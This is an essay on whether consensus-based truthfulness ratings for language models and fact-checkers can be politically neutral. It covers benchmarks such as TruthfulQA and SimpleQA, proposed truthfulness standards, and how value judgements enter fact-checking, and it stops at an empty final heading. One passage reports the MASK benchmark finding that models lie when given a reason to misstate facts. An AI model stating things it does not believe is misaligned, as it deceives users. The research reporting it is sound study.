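# Whether consensus-based truthfulness ratings for language models can be politically neutral

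## How truthfulness ratings are made and what neutrality could mean

A truthfulness rating is a score for how closely a statement, a language model or a publisher keeps to the truth, as judged by a stated authority. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to write by predicting text, much of it from the web, and they pick up the web's falsehoods in the process. Developers and outside researchers therefore test them, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions, each with an answer that counts as correct. An item is one such question or claim together with its answer. For publishers, a company or panel grades how far readers can trust each outlet as a whole, and the result is called a source reliability score.

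Raters cannot measure truth directly, so they usually rely on agreement. Under this consensus standard, a claim counts as true if experts, reference works, fact-checkers or a panel of raters agree that it is. People who build ratings on this standard often call them politically neutral. Critics reply that whoever chooses the claims, authorities and cut-offs is already taking a side.

The dispute is about five decisions that anyone who builds a rating has to make: which items to include, what each claim means, which authority settles it, how much agreement is enough, and how much each item or source counts towards the final score.

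### The five choices in TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) describes all five in enough detail to follow, down to the score for each kind of half-truth. The benchmark dates from the era of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the tests that modern models have saturated, meaning that it no longer tells strong models apart. It still matters as a template, and other researchers have used its answers to train reward models, which score a language model's output during training.

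TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Its authors wrote every question themselves rather than sampling what people ask chatbots. They wanted questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, on the theory that a model trained on human text will repeat it. They tested their first candidates on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it reliably got right, which left 437. They then used that experience to write another 380 without testing them. The questions therefore reflect the authors' judgement of where popular belief departs from the facts. Many are politically harmless, such as those about cracked knuckles, broken mirrors and lemmings. A few are not, such as those about who caused the 9/11 attacks or what a cold day implies about global warming. A critic would look first at how the questions were chosen, because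 a benchmark could draw its politically charged questions mainly from one side's errors and still have a correct answer key.

Lin and colleagues count a claim as true if it describes "the literal truth about the real world", a standard they compare to that of scientific articles or Wikipedia. Statements that hold only inside a belief system, such as astrology's account of Libras, count as false. Reading claims literally is itself a choice that can affect the rating, as one of the legal questions shows. Asked what items it is legal for anyone in the US to carry, GPT-3 answered with a gun, a knife or a club. Lin and colleagues marked that false, and their reference answer is that most items are legal except those that can serve as weapons. The rating depends on taking "for anyone" strictly. Many Americans may lawfully carry a gun, though not every person in every place, and a reader who took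 the question more loosely would grade the answer more kindly.

TruthfulQA took its true answers mostly from Wikipedia, with some from other listed sources, and added common variants. Its false answers came from a wider web search for misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories on each question's subject. The researchers who compiled these reference answers also graded the models' answers. About 80% of the models' answers closely matched a reference answer, and about 19% were tautologies, contradictions or nonsense. For the small remainder, the researchers checked sites like Our World in Data. Because grading by hand is slow, they also trained an LLM judge, a language model that rates the output of other models. It agreed with their verdicts 90–96% of the time, which shows how well it learned those verdicts but doesn't independently check them.

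A reference answer needed only one supporting source. For a model's answer, graders chose among 13 labels with preset scores, and any score of 0.5 or above counted as true. "Mostly true" (0.9), "qualified truth" (0.8) and "subjective" (0.5) therefore count as true, while "contradiction" (0.49) and "sometimes true" (0.2) count as false. Many political claims hold in some cases and fail in others, so a scheme like this counts them as false.

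TruthfulQA's final score counts every question once, so categories with more questions carry more weight. A more important choice was to count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. Under this definition "no comment" is truthful, and a model that said nothing else would score 100%. TruthfulQA therefore also reports the share of answers that are both true and informative. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. With the standard prompt, the smallest GPT-3 model gave 37.0% true answers and the largest only 20.4%, which is the basis of the paper's best-known finding, that larger models were less truthful. But the largest model gave more answers that were both true and informative, 18.2% compared with 14.2%.

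Lin and colleagues expected some disagreement with their answer key and recruited two outside researchers to estimate it. One, the "validator", saw 100 randomly drawn questions, each with one true and one false reference answer, and had to pick the true one. The validator disagreed with the answer key on 7% of them. The other, the "participant", wrote their own answers to 250 questions, with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question, and the authors marked 6% of those answers false. Both researchers worked quickly and probably made mistakes, so the authors estimated genuine disagreement at between 2% and 6%. The authors also reworded 43 questions to make them less ambiguous.

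These checks were good enough for comparing models whose scores differed by much more than that, but they are very weak evidence of political neutrality. Each check relied on one person, and the paper doesn't describe either person's politics. Random draws from 38 categories would have included few politically charged questions. The reported disagreement rate would still have been 7% if all seven of the validator's disagreements had concerned claims that one party strongly favors. No one asked the two researchers whether the set contained the right questions.

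TruthfulQA's creators have since narrowed their claims for the benchmark. In January 2025 they released a version with two answer options per question, because a model could do well on the older multiple-choice form by spotting the odd one out. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which announced the change, reports that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored close to the likely human level. It also says that the benchmark covers "only a narrow aspect of truthfulness".

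### Benchmarks with one indisputable answer

The makers of newer factuality benchmarks mostly avoid disputes over the answer key by including only questions that should not cause any. The template is SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, told their question writers that each question must have "a single, indisputable answer". A typical question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the team kept it only if the two answers matched and the supporting links came from at least two websites. After a third person answered 1,000 of the finished questions, the team concluded that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. Some of the faults were conflicts between respectable sources, such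 as the different dates that Wikipedia and history.com give for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

Haas and colleagues, at Google, cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. They dropped 101 questions that were ambiguous or whose sources pointed to different answers, though they corrected the answer key instead where they could. They dropped 44 more because the sources disagreed on a number by over 5%. Other cuts were unrelated to accuracy, such as the 809 questions removed because the websites behind the answers restrict how AI developers may use their content. They also chose how close numerical answers had to be, replacing many exact numbers with acceptable ranges. On the same 1,073 questions, that choice alone slightly raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, from 56.5% to 58.4%.

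*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google suite of four tests: questions about images, questions answered from memory, questions answered with web search, and answers that must stick to a supplied document. For the memory questions, every answer needs support in Wikipedia, and three annotators check each one against the web. They must mark an answer "inaccurate" if the topic is disputed, with both supporting and contradicting information online. A search question is included only if all three raters find its answer correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years.

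The overall FACTS score is a plain average of the four tests, and weighting them differently can change the ranking. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 61.8. Counting the search test twice would put GPT-5 ahead by about two and a half points. Declining to answer also lowers a model's score more than it did in TruthfulQA, which counted refusals as truthful. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, declined to answer 67.6% of the memory questions and scored 16.0% for accuracy, though it was right on about half of those it attempted.

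These selection rules allow political questions, and SimpleQA has 709 of them. But requiring one indisputable answer admits questions about when a law passed and excludes questions about whether it worked. Political disputes about fact are more often about questions of the second kind, such as what caused a rise in crime or who bears the cost of a tariff. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they measure factuality only on short questions with a single verifiable answer, and that nobody yet knows whether skill at these carries over to long responses. A high score is therefore weak evidence about how a model handles contested matters.

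Excluding disputed topics also requires someone to decide which topics are disputed. Applied literally, the FACTS rule would exclude TruthfulQA's question about 9/11, because many web pages blame the US government. Annotators presumably ignore contradictions of that kind, but if they do, they are deciding which sources can make a topic disputed, which again means choosing whom to treat as an authority.

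### Truthfulness and honesty

In everyday speech a truthful person is one who does not lie. Researchers on language models use the word more narrowly. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define two properties, each of which must hold for every statement S that a system makes:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.

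A model is honest if it says what it believes and truthful if what it says is true, so a model that repeats a myth it has absorbed is honest but not truthful. Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as a public standard because a third party can check it without knowing what a machine believes, or whether it believes anything. A developer who rewarded only honesty might also end up with a system that had learned to believe convenient falsehoods. They acknowledged that every mechanism for judging truth makes errors, and they worried that political interests might capture the judges.

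Honesty can be measured separately from accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested models on about 1,500 propositions with known answers, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They first put each model in a situation that gave it a reason to misstate the fact, such as drafting a press statement. They then asked it about the same proposition several times in neutral terms to establish its belief. If the statement and the belief differed, they counted a lie. They scored accuracy by comparing the belief with the known answer. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Ren and colleagues complain that developers often present truthfulness benchmarks as tests of honesty, when a better score may only reflect greater accuracy.

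The distinction matters for neutrality because an honesty score compares two outputs of the same model. Once the propositions are chosen, it needs no outside authority on the facts. A truthfulness rating always needs one, and the argument about political sides is an argument about that authority and the people who appoint it. (Ren and colleagues sidestepped even the choice of propositions to some extent, by leaving out anything subjective or widely debated.)

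### Four senses of neutrality

"Neutral" is a less precise word than "truthful". Political philosophers have argued for decades over whether the state should be neutral between citizens' ideas of a good life. Gerald Gaus, in *Liberal Neutrality*, observes that most of them seem to know whether they support neutrality but are confused about what it is. They often distinguish neutrality in the reasons for a policy from neutrality in its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* record that defenders of a neutral state usually mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) attributes to John Rawls the view that neutrality of procedure, aim and effect cannot all hold together, and that neutrality of effect is impossible.

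Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to AI systems in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They argue that even verifying neutrality is difficult, because intentions are hard to know and consequences are hard to predict. They conclude that complete neutrality is impossible, but they borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, so it is still worth asking how close a given system comes to it, and in which respect.

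For truthfulness ratings, four respects are worth keeping apart:

| Sense | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Value neutrality | Nobody needs a contested value judgement to produce the rating |
| Procedural neutrality | The same rules apply whichever political side a claim helps |
| Error neutrality | The rating's mistakes fall equally on both political sides |
| Outcome neutrality | Both political sides end up with equal scores, flags or approval |

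Outcome neutrality is the easiest kind to check because it only requires counting. Error neutrality is much harder to check because finding a rating's mistakes requires a better authority than the rating itself, and the two sides may not accept any such authority on contested claims.

A rating can have one kind of neutrality and lack another. Suppose a fact-checking system examines 100 claims from each of two parties, and 10 of Party A's claims and 30 of Party B's are false. The parties' base rates, meaning the shares of their claims that are actually false, are then 10% and 30%. A system that applies the same rule to both parties and makes no mistakes will flag 10 claims from A and 30 from B. It has procedural and error neutrality but lacks outcome neutrality.

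Party B objects, and the operators adjust the cut-off for each party until both have 20 flags. To make the outcomes equal, the system must flag at least 10 true claims from A and pass at least 10 false ones from B. Its mistakes therefore all favour B, and it no longer applies the same rule to both parties.

Or suppose the operators apply a single rule, that a claim fails unless an encyclopedia supports it, and the encyclopedia has little on the subjects Party B talks about. Although the rule is the same for everyone, some true claims from B will fail where similar claims from Party A would pass.

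None of these counts can establish value neutrality, because someone chose the 200 claims, decided what each one meant and named the authority that would judge it. The main views about these ratings differ on whether such decisions always involve a contested value judgement, or whether on some questions the facts leave nothing to contest.

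## The view that ratings of settled facts are neutral

People who think truthfulness ratings can be neutral would limit verdicts of true and false to settled questions, meaning questions on which nearly everyone who investigates thoroughly agrees. For example, water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at the coast, and a rater who marks the opposite claim false has not taken a political side. On all other questions, raters would penalise only overconfidence.

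Evans and colleagues developed this view in detail, as a standard that governments or industry bodies could apply to AI systems. They hoped the standard would catch egregious untruths while leaving room for reasonable people to disagree.

### Negligent falsehoods

No AI system can avoid every false statement, so the proposed standard prohibits only negligent falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A chatbot would be negligent if it named Sydney as the capital of Australia, but not if it gave a shop's old closing time a minute after the owner changed it, because no system could have detected the change so soon. Because the comparison is with contemporary systems, the standard can become stricter as the technology improves.

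To apply the standard, a rater first establishes the ground truth, as far as anyone can, and then asks whether the system should have known that its statement was probably false. Neither step depends on the statement's consequences. Evans and colleagues considered a standard against damaging falsehoods instead, but tracing damage is difficult and expensive, and some victims never realise that they were deceived. Ignoring consequences also helps with neutrality, because raters don't have to agree on which consequences are bad.

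*Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a critique posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, argues that if penalties ignore impact, a trivial slip costs a company as much as a lie that earns it millions. A penalty large enough to deter the lie would make most kinds of AI uneconomic, and a smaller one would leave the lie profitable. Taking impact into account would solve that problem, but raters would then have to judge harms again. Even if penalties ignore impact, someone has to decide how likely a falsehood must be before it is "unacceptably" likely, and that arguably depends on how much harm mistakes do.

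### Settled questions and revisable verdicts

Some people sincerely believe that the Earth is flat. If sincere disagreement were enough to make a question open, raters could settle almost nothing, so the test for a settled question refers to thorough investigators rather than the public. Under this test, the shape of the Earth is settled, and a system that asserts the Earth is flat has committed a negligent falsehood. The system could still report that some people believe this, or explain their arguments, because Evans and colleagues want AI systems to be free to present alternative views as long as they remain truthful.

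In the forum discussion of the paper by Evans and colleagues, one reader objected that a consensus-based standard enforces whatever a society accepts. A 16th-century version would have produced an AI that recommended leeches for fevers. Limiting the consensus to thorough investigators only partly answers this objection, because physicians had looked into fevers more thoroughly than anyone else at the time.

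Evans and colleagues want even settled verdicts to stay open to revision, because any judge of truth will make errors. They worry about "ossification," in which an official answer is built into the AI systems that everyone consults and people gradually stop questioning it. They recommend that the bodies judging AI statements not be strongly anchored on precedent, and that standards for AI not spill over into the norms and laws on human speech. An AI system that found evidence against the medical use of leeches could then say so, provided it was open about the weight of opinion on the other side.

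### The minimum-wage example

Many claims about policy are not settled in this sense. When raters do not know how to settle a question, Evans and colleagues suggest penalising overconfident statements and allowing all sufficiently unconfident ones. In their example, a system fails if it says "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment", because this states one side of an ongoing dispute as fact. It passes if it says that minimum wage laws do not seem to reduce employment substantially in most places, and adds that many people disagree with this reading of the evidence. It may also report the results of surveys of economists, which a rater can check without knowing how minimum wages affect employment.

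The best argument for the view is that the rater never has to pick a side. The flat statement that a high minimum wage destroys jobs fails by the same rule as the flat statement that it doesn't, and a hedged version of either passes. Progressives and conservatives both lose the right to have an AI system state their position as beyond dispute. TruthfulQA, in contrast, needs a true answer for every question, so it could not leave a question open in this way.

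However, because the rule judges statements one at a time, it can miss bias in a system's selection of statements. Both hedged statements pass, so a system that always gave the progressive one and never the conservative one would have a perfect record. Evans and colleagues mention the possibility of a separate standard for "impartial" systems, and something like it would be needed to catch this bias. Survey reports have the same weakness, because a system can accurately report only the survey whose wording happened to suit one side.

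### Political capture and the proposed remedies

Evans and colleagues warn that their own proposal could be abused. Political interests would have reason to capture a body that decides what AI systems may assert, and could use it for censorship and propaganda. They suggest having several rating bodies instead of one, or decentralising the work along the lines of Wikipedia, open-source software projects or prediction markets, where people bet on how a question will turn out. Decentralised systems might be harder to take over because they rely on many people who live far apart and are hard to identify.

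They also noted that having more bodies has a drawback, because someone is more likely to capture at least one. But it also raises the chance that at least one stays free. Suppose there are five bodies and each independently has a 20% chance of being captured. The chance that at least one is captured is 67%, and the chance that at least one stays free is over 99.9%. If each has a 90% chance of being captured, the chance that at least one stays free is still 41%. Whether more bodies help therefore depends mostly on whether the public can tell which ones are honest. On a politically contested question, each side will probably think its own body is the honest one.

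Readers on the Alignment Forum were less optimistic than Evans and colleagues. One predicted that the paper would inspire "prestigious Ministries of Truth" that trained AI systems to be "truthful" by sticking to the party line. Without this training, the reader argued, AI systems would say so much nonsense that people would learn to distrust them. Certified systems would also say false things wherever the party line was false, but people would believe them. On this argument, a politically captured rating could be worse than no rating.

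*AMA on Truthful AI*, a question session the paper's authors held that October, responded to this objection. They thought some regulation was likely anyway once AI systems had repeatedly deceived people in novel ways, so it was better to work out early which versions would be good or bad. They also doubted that unregulated systems would be obviously unreliable. A system that constantly said wildly false things would not be very useful, and one with an engaging style could win devoted followers while saying dubious things, as human charlatans do. The reader who had raised the objection accepted that regulation was likely, but expected regulation inspired by the paper to differ little from what would have come anyway.

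Another reader questioned the decentralised models because many people complain of left-wing bias in Wikipedia and in academia, which also judges truth in a decentralised way. Open-source projects and prediction markets work where the answer becomes clear fairly soon, because code runs or fails and an election has a winner. No market can settle what causes differences in outcomes between two social groups. Decentralisation is therefore weakest as a remedy on the questions where political capture is most likely.

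Evans and colleagues replied that capture is a matter of degree, and that one can ask what percentage of a mechanism's answers are false because of bias. They expected most questions people ask AI to be uncontroversial, including questions about science, mathematics and engineering, and local questions such as whether a doctor has expertise in a particular field. Only an extremely biased mechanism would get those wrong.

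This is a good reason to think such ratings would be useful, but a weaker reason to think they would be neutral. If 2% of questions are political and a mechanism gives slanted answers to half of them, only 1% of its answers are slanted, but it is very unreliable on political questions. The reader who criticised the decentralised models also doubted that the damage would be limited to those questions. An AI system trained on the verdicts of a slightly biased judge is not simply learning to tell the truth, and nobody can be sure what it is learning instead.

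The paper also suggests making the standards optional, so that people could choose among competing bodies or use none. A third reader thought each major ideology would end up running its own AI systems and its own censors. Most people, who do not fully agree with any ideology, would have to accept some propaganda whichever they chose. In that case, competition would protect people from a single official truth but would not give them a rating that both sides accept.

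### Forethought's newer version

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) apply similar ideas to people as well as to AI systems. Forethought is a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, and it thanks two of the authors of the 2021 paper, Owain Evans and Lukas Finnveden, for their input. (It would also like to see something like Community Notes, the reader-written corrections on the social network X, across the whole internet.)

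One of Forethought's proposals is a browser tool that tracks the reliability of public figures. The tool would collect a person's past statements, sample specific claims and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would then check whether the factual claims agree with primary sources, whether the predictions came true and whether the person kept the promises in good time. Each type would get its own rating, and people who do badly would get a warning. Users could inspect the evaluations and adjust the method. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars.

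Predictions and promises are easier to rate neutrally. If a minister promised 10,000 new homes by June, the minister chose the test, and the rater needs only a count of homes. Many factual claims come with no such test. For vague claims, Forethought would average over the plausible interpretations, weighting each by its plausibility. For controversial domains, its best guess is to let users name the sources they trust, to mark the matter as controversial, or both.

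Letting users name their sources respects disagreement, but it gives up a common rating. Two voters could look up the same senator and get opposite results, each correct according to the sources that voter chose. Marking claims as controversial keeps the rating common, but it can affect the parties unequally. Suppose two politicians each make 100 claims, half of them on settled questions, and each is wrong 20 times. If 15 of the first politician's errors and 5 of the second's concern settled questions, a tool that scores only those questions will report error rates of 30% and 10%, even though the politicians are equally unreliable and every verdict is correct.

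Forethought also proposes tests of what it calls epistemic virtue in AI systems. In a flip test, the tester swaps the ideology or organisation attached to a position, keeps everything else the same and looks for a change in the answer. Other tests measure whether a system flatters its users and whether its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A "pedantic mode" would extract every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to a system and check each one against sources. The flip test is the most useful of these for political neutrality because, like an honesty score, it needs no outside authority. It can show that a system treats the two sides differently, but not which answer was mistaken.

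### Who decides that a question is settled

The neutrality of all these proposals depends on the line between settled and open questions, and the test for drawing it leaves a lot to the rater's judgment. People who believe the US government carried out the 9/11 attacks often think they have investigated more thoroughly than anyone. Excluding them because they reached the wrong conclusion is circular. A rater could instead exclude them because they lack credentials or published research. That rule is usable, but it lets universities and journals decide who counts, and the politics of those institutions are part of the dispute.

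A reader of the paper by Evans and colleagues wrote on another forum that "it is often controversial whether a given statement is controversial". The reader's main example was the pandemic, when social media platforms treated health authorities' advice as if it settled the question and suppressed or labelled posts that contradicted it, although the authorities were often mistaken.

The distinction between settled and open questions is still useful. Raters would conclude that the Earth is round whether they consulted geographers, all academics or only conservative academics. They could check other items in the same way, by changing the definition of a thorough investigator and seeing whether the verdict changes. If the verdict stays the same, the choice of authority made no difference and the charge of taking sides is weak. If it changes, the rater has in effect taken a side by choosing an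 authority, and should probably move the item to the open questions. This would make ratings more neutral, but they would cover less of what people argue about.

Passing such a check would not guarantee truth. *Truthfulness standards and credibility* describes "cherished illusions", false beliefs that almost everyone shares and strongly wants to keep. Few companies would let their AI system contradict one in the face of a public outcry, and a system that had to stay consistent would need further falsehoods to support it. A rating that enforced an illusion shared by both parties would be wrong even though it favoured neither. The critique also questions treating capture as an accident that might befall a well-run standard, arguing that "Success is capture by a process we like". It grants that there may be principled reasons to prefer one process to another, but predicts that control will go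 to the powerful by default.

### Whether hedging rules bear equally on both sides

A rule against overconfidence requires someone to judge how confident a statement is. The reader who raised the pandemic pointed Evans and colleagues to two ratings by PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site. Donald Trump said there were "no guns whatsoever" at the Capitol riot of January 6, which PolitiFact rated false. Joe Biden said people vaccinated against the coronavirus "cannot spread it to you", which PolitiFact rated half true. Both statements literally rule out any exception, but could be loose ways of saying "very few". The reader complained that PolitiFact had read Trump's statement literally and Biden's loosely.

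A defender of the paper replied that Trump's statement deserved a somewhat larger penalty, because "whatsoever" signals that it is meant literally, while "cannot" may only express a rule of thumb. The reader answered that "cannot" is the stronger claim, because it means that something is impossible, not merely that it did not happen. A critic chose these two verdicts to make a point, so they are weak evidence about PolitiFact's overall record. Still, two careful people could not agree on which statement was more overconfident. The defender proposed a more precise procedure for listing the possible meanings of an ambiguous statement and judging each one. That would leave less room for favouritism, though someone would still have to decide how plausible each meaning is.

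The effect on listeners may also be unequal. Evans and colleagues assume that less confidence always makes a statement less likely to count as a negligent falsehood. *Truthfulness standards and credibility* argues that hedging can itself mislead. If a system known to be knowledgeable says it has no idea about something but reports the consensus, people will suspect that the consensus is shaky. If a rater wrongly classed one party's well-supported claims as open, AI systems would hedge them, and listeners would believe them less than the evidence warrants. This is a form of false balance, the presentation of two positions as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. The opposite mistake, classing an open question as settled, lets a system state one party's view flatly and penalises it for stating the other's.

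Forethought would partly correct for excessive hedging by marking systems down for caveats that hide what they are claiming, and by scoring stated probabilities with rules that reward accuracy. One such rule penalizes a system by the square of the gap between its stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with a 70% chance, the average penalty is 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so the rule discourages both too little confidence and too much. This works for forecasts of elections and inflation, which can eventually be compared with a result. There is never such a result for the general effect of minimum wages on employment, so a rater still has to judge how much doubt a system should express.

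## The view that every rating contains value judgements

According to the second main view, deciding how much doubt a statement should express is a value judgement, and nobody can rate claims without making several such judgements. Most of its defenders are philosophers of science or political scientists who study fact-checking. They argue that values affect four decisions: which claims to check, whose agreement counts as consensus, what words like "misleading" and "extremist" mean, and how certain a rater must be before calling a claim false.

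### Which claims get checked

In 2019 two scientists published an opinion article that challenged the reliability of climate models. Facebook's fact-checkers flagged it as false news. The scientists objected, and Facebook removed the label because the article was opinion. Stewart (2021) notes in *Detecting Fake News* that the two clearly wanted readers to accept claims that other scientists reject. More climate data would not have settled whether to rate the article, because the dispute was about whether it counted as opinion.

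When Democrats said that Donald Trump was responsible for a government shutdown, the Associated Press rated the claim a half-truth because "it takes two sides to shut down the government". According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Good Way to Fact-Check Public Figures in Real Time?*, critics wondered how a fact-checker could rate the assignment of blame at all.

Fact-checkers also choose different claims from the many that are plainly checkable. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that both had checked only one in 10 statements. The overlap is larger for a closely watched politician. *Cross-Checking Journalistic Fact-Checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found that the Post had covered 77.4% of PolitiFact's checks of Trump's false and misleading statements. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes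 automated systems that begin with a "check-worthiness" algorithm, which picks the posts that most deserve a check, but somebody still has to decide what makes a post worth checking.

The selection of claims to check is nevertheless weak support for the view that verdicts themselves contain values. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953), the classic statement of the wider argument about science, sets this point aside as too weak. Defenders of value-free science can reply that choosing a problem comes before the inquiry and isn't part of its method. A correct verdict on how many homes a government built is still correct even if the rater could have checked its crime figures instead. Selection matters more when someone combines verdicts into a score for a politician or a language model, although outsiders can test a list of items for slant.

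### Whose agreement counts

In July 2025 the website FactCheck.org called Trump's justification for higher tariffs on European goods misleading. The right-leaning American Enterprise Institute (AEI) complained that the proof consisted of one economist's remark and vague references to unnamed experts. It also criticised a Washington Post fact-check of Senator Ted Cruz on the origins of COVID, which relied on "interviews with actual scientists". AEI calls these appeals to authority rather than proofs. That is a weak objection on its own, because most of what non-specialists know about trade or viruses comes from authorities. A stronger objection is that readers could not tell how the fact-checkers chose their experts or how many other experts disagreed.

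Consulting more experts helps, but someone still has to choose them. Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) argue in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation* that any appeal to scientific consensus depends on earlier judgements about which scientists are credible and how much agreement counts as a consensus.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) describes a case in which experts disagreed about the same evidence. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats dosed with dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists re-examined the slides of the rats' livers in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and the tumour counts changed each time. The seven pathologists on the 1990 panel used a new classification system that was supposed to make such slides easier to judge,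 but they still disagreed, so they voted. The published article reported "consensus" wherever at least four of the seven agreed, and Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation based on that reading. If a chatbot repeated the 1978 counts today, its truthfulness rating would depend on which group of pathologists the rater trusted and whether the rater accepted four votes out of seven as a consensus.

### What the words mean

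While seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, Beto O'Rourke proposed ending the tax exemption of religious organisations that oppose same-sex marriage. Stewart compares three headlines about the proposal. ABC News described it in roughly those terms, National Review wrote that O'Rourke wanted to "oppress" the church, and LGBTQ Nation called him "ahead of his time". Philosophers call words like "oppress" thick concepts because they describe something and also judge it. Two people can agree on every detail of the tax proposal and still disagree about whether it is oppression, and further evidence will not settle their disagreement.

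"Extremist" works the same way. A rater could define it as distance from average opinion, but by that definition many American abolitionists of the 1830s were extremists. If the definition also requires the views to be dangerous or unreasonable, the rater has to decide which views those are.

One remedy is to rewrite the claim so that a rater checks whether O'Rourke proposed to end the exemption, without judging the word "oppress". Stewart accepts that some problems are easy in this sense, such as whether an event took place or whether a politician said the quoted words. She also argues that even ABC's phrase "same-sex marriage" assumes a view of what marriage can be, though people who disagree about that would still know which organisations O'Rourke meant. Rewriting the claim makes the verdict more neutral, but it no longer covers what the headlines disagreed about.

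The verdicts contain evaluative words too. Suppose a senator says crime is up, in a year when thefts rose 10% and murders fell 10%. A rater who calls this "mostly true" or "mostly false" has in effect decided how many thefts matter as much as one murder. The journalism institute Poynter (2017) concedes that assigning a rating is "an editorial, not a scientific, method".

"Misleading" is even harder to rate because it depends on the audience. One of Trump's campaign ads said that Joe Biden had pressured Ukraine to fire a prosecutor, and that the prosecutor had been investigating a company connected with Biden's son. Stewart considers these claims at least mostly true, but finds the ad's implication that Biden did this to protect his son questionable. A viewer who knew the story well would not have been misled, so the rater has to guess what most viewers know.

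Uscinski and colleagues point out that researchers who call a claim misleading have presumably not been misled themselves, and should therefore show that it misleads other people. Raters could show the ad to a sample of voters and ask what they now believe. They would then be measuring the ad's effect instead of guessing it, but someone would still have to decide how many misled voters are too many. Snopes, another fact-checking site, checks even obvious satire on the grounds that a tiny percentage of a global audience is still a lot of people.

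### How sure a rater must be

Even with a clear claim and agreed experts, the evidence is never complete. Rudner argues that because no evidence proves a hypothesis beyond all doubt, scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject it. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so Rudner concludes that scientists make value judgements as part of their scientific work.

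Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk, a term from Carl Hempel. Hempel listed four possible outcomes: accepting a true hypothesis, rejecting a false one, accepting a false one and rejecting a true one. Douglas explains that Hempel thought a rule for accepting hypotheses had no clear meaning until someone had put a value on each outcome.

For a truthfulness rating, this leads to a simple formula. Let p be the probability that a claim is false, W the cost of wrongly labelling a true claim false, and M the cost of missing a false one. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. The rater has two options:

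- **Label the claim false.** This is a mistake if the claim is true, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)W.
- **Leave it unlabelled.** This is a mistake if the claim is false, so the expected cost is pM.

Labelling is the better option when (1 − p)W is less than pM. Adding pW to both sides gives W < p(W + M), so the rater should label the claim false when

p > W/(W + M).

Two raters can agree about the evidence and still reach opposite decisions because they weigh mistakes differently. Suppose that a few days before an election, a candidate says that hundreds of noncitizens are registered to vote in a county. Both raters study the records and conclude that the claim is 80% likely to be false. The first thinks labelling a true claim would be as bad as letting a false one pass, so the threshold for a label is 50% and the claim gets one. The second thinks labelling a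 true claim would be nine times as bad, so the threshold is 90% and the claim gets no label. If letting a false claim pass counts as one unit of harm, labelling has an expected harm of 0.2 for the first rater and 1.8 for the second, while leaving the claim alone has an expected harm of 0.8 for both.

The formula also shows when differences in values have little effect on a rating. If a claim is 99.9% likely to be false, a rater would leave it unlabelled only if they thought a wrongful label was at least 999 times as bad as a missed falsehood. Hardly anyone would think that about a claim on the shape of the Earth. Rating a settled question still involves a value judgement, but almost any reasonable one leads to the same verdict. This is the best defence of ratings that stick to settled questions, and it makes the presence of value judgements a weak criticism of them.

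One objection is that raters could publish the 80% and let readers apply their own thresholds. Rudner considered a similar proposal for science and replied that stating a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. He is right, but I doubt his reply matters much here, because reporting 80% when the right figure is 78% will rarely do much harm.

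Douglas's stronger reply is that values affect the evidence before anyone calculates a probability. The pathologists who examined the rat liver slides had to classify borderline cases. Counting all of them as healthy would make dioxin look safer than it is and might lead to too little regulation, while counting all of them as cancerous would risk too much regulation. The county's records would have borderline cases too, such as voters listed as noncitizens in an old file who may since have become citizens. The 80% figure depends on how the raters treated those people.

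Douglas thinks values can legitimately influence how much evidence someone demands, but are not evidence. A scientist who sees a tumour because they want to see it has made an error. *Risk Analysis in Automated Misinformation Detection* (2026) applies similar reasoning to machine-learning detectors, using models of risk that account for how each item affects people.

### The dispute over fact-checking

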